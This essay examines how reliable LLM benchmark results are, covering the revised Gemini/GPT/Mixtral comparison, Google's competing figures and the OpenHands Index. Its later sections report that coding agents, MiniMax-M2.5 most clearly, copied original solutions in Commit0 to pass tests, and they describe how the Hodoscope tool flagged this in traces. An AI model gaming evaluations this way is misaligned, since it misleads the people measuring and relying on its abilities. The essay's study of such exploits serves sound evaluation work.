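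The wording may be left over from the first version, in which Gemini Pro led GPT-4 Turbo by 1.6 points on the unblocked samples, according to Slator. Neither way of counting gives much reason to prefer one model in general, since eight coin flips, one per language, would give five or more heads 36% of the time. For a particular language, its own score is a better guide than any of these averages.

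### The limits the team acknowledged

The team used fairly standard prompts, without searching for the best one for each model, and warns that its results depend on the prompts it chose. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering the MMLU questions widened the gap between Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because they describe only how the results might vary with a different sample of questions and the same prompt.

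Repeated runs would also have helped, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang estimates that, with one answer per problem, two models that each solve about half of HumanEval must typically differ by about eight points for the gap to be significant. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this threshold to two to four points.

Another limit is that the team tested commercial services, whose providers can update a model or its content filter at any time without changing the model's name. The results therefore describe the services as they were in December 2023, and someone who reran the published code a few months later might have got different scores even if neither party had made a mistake. The results for blocked translations were especially likely to change, since a provider can loosen a filter much more easily than it can retrain a model.

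The team did not measure contamination. It tried to limit the problem by using many kinds of task, including some, such as WebArena's, whose answers were not widely available online. That is sensible, but it doesn't protect individual results. HumanEval had been public since 2021, and if GPT-3.5 Turbo had seen more of the solutions in training than Gemini Pro had, some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 24-problem lead would reflect memory instead of programming skill. The lead is far too large to be sampling error, but a significance test can't show whether it came from memory or skill.

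## Did publishing the details help others find mistakes?

The Gemini paper's scores changed substantially when the team revised it in December 2023, six days after its release. Mixtral's score rose from 41.76 to 60.76 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Gemini Pro's score rose from 69.67 to 76.42 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 42.60 to 52.62 on ODEX, a test of writing short Python code that uses a wide range of libraries.

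Gemini Pro solved 89 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems after the setup changed. In the revised paper, it solves 21 fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The choice of setup therefore changed Gemini Pro's score by about four times the gap between the two models, which the team was trying to measure.

### What changed in six days

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, noticed that the team had tested an unofficial version of Mixtral. The team had also left Gemini's safety filters on, which blocked some responses. It turned them off for the second version of the paper. It also changed some of the prompts, partly after talks with Google's team.

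Because these changes were all made between the same two versions, most of the shifts in scores have no single known cause. Neither Google's filters nor the wrong copy of Mixtral could have affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its ten-point gain on ODEX probably came from new prompts or code. Mixtral's 19-point gain most likely came mainly from using the right model, though new prompts may have helped. For Gemini Pro on GSM8K, the filters and the prompts are both plausible causes. The team could have separated the causes by changing one thing at a time, but that would have required several more runs.

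Leaving the filters on wasn't exactly a mistake, because customers who keep the default settings get the filtered service. Researchers, however, want to know what the model can do without the filters. Disabling them didn't lift every restriction, since Gemini Pro still returned almost no translations for twelve languages in the revised paper.

The corrections changed the sizes of the gaps between models but not the main ranking. GPT-4 Turbo stayed well ahead, and Gemini Pro stayed slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini Pro's original GSM8K score was 8.3 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo's final score, far more than sampling error would explain. Its final score was 1.6 points below, a gap that could be due to chance. Mixtral still usually trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its original BIG-Bench Hard score came from the wrong model and was no reason to dismiss it.

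It is less clear that publishing the details exposed these problems. Mensch needed to know which copy of Mixtral the team had used, but a surprisingly low score would have been enough to make him ask. The published prompts presumably made the talks with Google easier. There is no sign that anybody found a mistake by reading the released outputs. The episode does support the more modest claim that a team with well-organized code can correct its mistakes in days.

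All three of these large corrections also raised scores. That is partly because errors in a harness tend to lower scores, since an item counts as right only if the prompt, the model's reply and the answer extraction all work. It may also be because Mistral and Google had strong reason to look into a low score for their own models, while no company has the same reason to report that its score is too high.

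### Google's numbers and the press

Google disputed the result. According to Analytics Insight's *Gemini Loses to GPT-3.5 Turbo, According to Study*, a representative said that Gemini Pro had done better than GPT-3.5 in the company's own research, and that the larger Gemini Ultra, due in early 2024, had outscored GPT-4.

Google's technical report on Gemini, from earlier that December, does show Gemini Pro ahead on all three of these benchmarks:

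| Benchmark | Google: Gemini Pro | Google: GPT-3.5 | Neubig's team: Gemini Pro | Neubig's team: GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.13 | 70.0 | 65.22 | 67.75 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 57.1 | 76.42 | 78.01 |
| HumanEval | 67.7 | 48.1 | 59.76 | 74.39 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the settings. On GSM8K, Gemini Pro answered each problem 32 times and Google scored the most common answer, while GPT-3.5's figure came from one answer per problem. On MMLU, Gemini Pro reasoned through each question eight times and Google took the majority answer when enough of the eight agreed, while GPT-3.5 answered once. This kind of voting usually raises a score, because a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another more than its right ones do.

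Voting can't explain the difference on HumanEval, where both models had a single try. That difference comes mostly from the GPT-3.5 scores. OpenAI had published the same three GPT-3.5 figures in March 2023, and the service that Neubig's team tested in December was evidently much better at programming and mathematics. Google's claim was therefore true of an older GPT-3.5 under settings that favored Gemini. The team's claim was true of the services on sale in December 2023 with one answer from each, so its comparison was more useful to buyers at the time.

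Klu, a software vendor, made a related objection on its blog that the paper merely reran benchmarks and got lower scores than the official ones. Rerunning them was the purpose of the paper. The objection is also wrong about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored about 21 points above the official figure on GSM8K. It is partly reasonable for Gemini Pro and Mixtral, since the paper's first version shows how easily an outside team can underrate a model.

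The press reported the first version's results. On 21 December, three days before the correction, Cheung (2023) told newsletter readers in *Gemini gets schooled by... GPT 3.5?* that Gemini had done worse than free OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT says study* noted that Google had reported much higher scores and concluded that companies' own benchmark results are not a reliable measure. That was reasonable advice, but the independent figures it relied on also changed soon afterwards.

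### The OpenHands Index

OpenHands picked the index's five kinds of task after looking at what customers of its cloud service ask agents to do. Each kind has one benchmark behind it:

| Kind of task | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Fixing reported bugs in Python projects | SWE-Bench Verified |
| Building software from scratch ("greenfield" work) | Commit0 |
| Improving the visible part of web applications | SWE-Bench Multimodal, filtered for accuracy |
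| Writing tests that reproduce a bug | SWT-Bench |
| Looking up technical information | GAIA |

The index reports accuracy, cost and running time, and its overall score is the plain average of the five accuracies. OpenHands explains on the index's site that the cost figures use the prices model providers charged on the day of the test, and it invites others to submit results there. Each published trace records the model's inputs and outputs, the commands the agent ran and how long each step took.

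At launch in January 2026, the index covered nine models, with Claude Opus 4.5 first and GPT-5.2 Codex a close second. About three months later, Michelini and Neubig ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, with GPT-5.5 close behind, and rated DeepSeek's model as solid at a tenth of Claude's price. On 2 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the index with an average of 71.88, followed by Opus 4.7 (68.18), Opus 4.6 (66.72) and GPT-5.5 (65.94). GLM-5.1, an open model from China, was ninth with 58.24. Newer models have come out since.

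### A shortcut in Commit0

Commit0 gives an agent a specification, the skeleton of a Python library and a set of tests, and the agent has to write the missing code. In February 2026, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that agents could still reach the original solution from inside the task, and that some had copied it.

They found this with a tool that Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe in *Hodoscope*. The tool splits each trace into single actions, and a language model rewrites every action as a short description of what the agent did and why, leaving out names specific to the project. A second model turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar actions end up close together on a two-dimensional map. The tool then calculates how densely each model's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density for the other models. A large positive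 difference marks something that model does and the others mostly don't. A person reads a few actions from that area and decides whether they are a problem.

The researchers compared traces from 15 models on Commit0. One area stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and they saw the copying after reading a few actions there. The search took less than ten minutes.

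The traces may deserve more of the credit than the tool. By the researchers' count, 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions used the shortcut, so someone reading its actions at random would have found one after about six. Recognizing the shortcut is harder. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it classified the action as routine and changed its assessment only after they described the exploit. Comparing models helps a human reader in the same way, by showing what is unusual, but it works poorly when every model takes the same shortcut.

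The scores could not have confirmed the copying, and the finished code would have shown only that it passed the tests. The running times offered a clue, because MiniMax-M2.5 took 376 seconds on average, less than half the time of GPT-5.2 Codex. But a fast model might just be efficient, and ruling that out required the traces. MiniMax had no reason to question its score, unlike Mistral two years earlier.

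Still, the check was not fully independent. The three researchers work at Neubig's university, and they thank him and OpenHands in their paper for suggesting and supporting experiments. Outsiders could have done the same analysis with the public traces, but this case doesn't show that they usually do. *Hodoscope* also cites a public report of much the same problem in SWE-bench from September 2025, four months before the index launched, so a check for known faults might have caught this one earlier.

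### What two tasks can show

OpenHands closed the shortcut and reran the models. Neubig published the scores and running times from before and after. Converted into tasks, they look like this:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 8 → 3 | 376 → 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4 → 2 | 826 → 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 10 → 8 | 838 → 1,079 s |
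| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 5 → 3 | 1,411 → 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 3 → 1 | 2,314 → 2,921 s |

The task counts assume a test of 16 tasks. The scores strongly suggest this size because each is a multiple of one sixteenth. The full benchmark described in *Commit0* (2024) has 54 libraries, and no whole number out of 54 gives 18.8%. A shorter version, Commit0-Lite, has 16 libraries, according to *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026). That paper treats the differences it found between setups on Commit0-Lite as only indicative, since it ran each setup once.

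Neubig's post infers from the similar drops of the last four models, about 12 to 13 points, that they too had used the shortcut to some degree. The similarity means little, though. Each of them lost exactly two tasks, and scores on this test can only move in steps of 6.25 points. (The small differences in the post, such as 12.4 against 12.6, come from rounding.)

Agents also vary from run to run. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of five of the 16 tasks and always gets the same result on the other eleven. Even if nothing changed between two runs, the second would score at least two tasks lower about 17% of the time. A loss of two tasks by any one of the four models is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

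Four such losses together are more persuasive. Under the same assumptions, the chance that four models would all drop that far by luck is less than one in a thousand, provided nobody picked them because they had dropped. OpenHands doesn't say in the post how it chose which models to list. If it had rerun the other 14 models and shown only those that dropped, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing four or more drops this large by luck. The list also probably leaves out some models that used the shortcut. The researchers' announcement, *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, names Claude Opus as another model that did, and no Claude model is in the table.

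The running times are more informative. MiniMax-M2.1 took 3.6 times as long after the fix, almost the same increase as MiniMax-M2.5, so it very likely relied on the shortcut as well. GPT-5.2-Codex and Kimi-K2-Thinking slowed down by a little over a quarter, which is inconclusive. DeepSeek's model got faster, whereas one would expect an agent that had lost a shortcut to slow down. *Hodoscope* states in its abstract that the fault inflated the scores of at least five models, but these figures are not enough to establish that. Searching the four models' traces for the copying would settle the question.

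The evidence on MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because the copying is directly visible in the traces. Losing credit for five tasks lowered its overall average by about six points. Before the fix, OpenHands had ranked it fourth on the index and called it the first open model to beat Claude Sonnet in its recent tests. By June it had dropped out of the top fifteen, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained there with a score of 53.00. Some of the advice in the launch post is also in doubt. The post praised DeepSeek's model for greenfield work in particular, but after the fix the model was credited with only three of the 16 greenfield tasks.

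Commit0's small size also affects the current standings. One task is worth 1.25 points of a model's overall average, about 31 times as much as one of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. In June, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-5.1 were within 0.6 points of one another, so a single Commit0 task could have reversed their order. Opus 4.8's lead of 3.7 points equals about three Commit0 tasks.

### What OpenHands stands to gain

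The index's usual conclusion, that different models suit different tasks, is also a good reason to buy an agent like OpenHands', which works with any of them. The launch post lists the ability to switch models among the advantages of such agents. The conclusion may still be true, but the company will probably notice evidence for it sooner than evidence against it.

The choice of agent matters more. Every model on the index runs inside OpenHands' own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI build Claude Code and Codex CLI around their own models. Those models may well do better there, but the index can't measure the difference. Its scores measure how well a model works in OpenHands, which is what the company's customers need to know but only a rough guide for everyone else.

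Even within that framework, the conditions differ. The June snapshot lists the OpenHands version used for each result, ranging from 1.8.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.18.1 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some of the apparent progress from one Claude model to the next could come from improvements to OpenHands. Rerunning one older model on the newest version would give an idea of how much.

The company handled the Commit0 fault well. It published the lower scores under its chief scientist's name within about three weeks of launching the index. One of the models that lost most was MiniMax-M2.5, an inexpensive model the company had just been recommending. Neubig told TFiR that MiniMax was the company's favorite for keeping costs down. In his post, he blames the benchmark's setup and still describes MiniMax-M2.5 as a capable model. He also promises further checks for similar faults, including regular use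 of Hodoscope.
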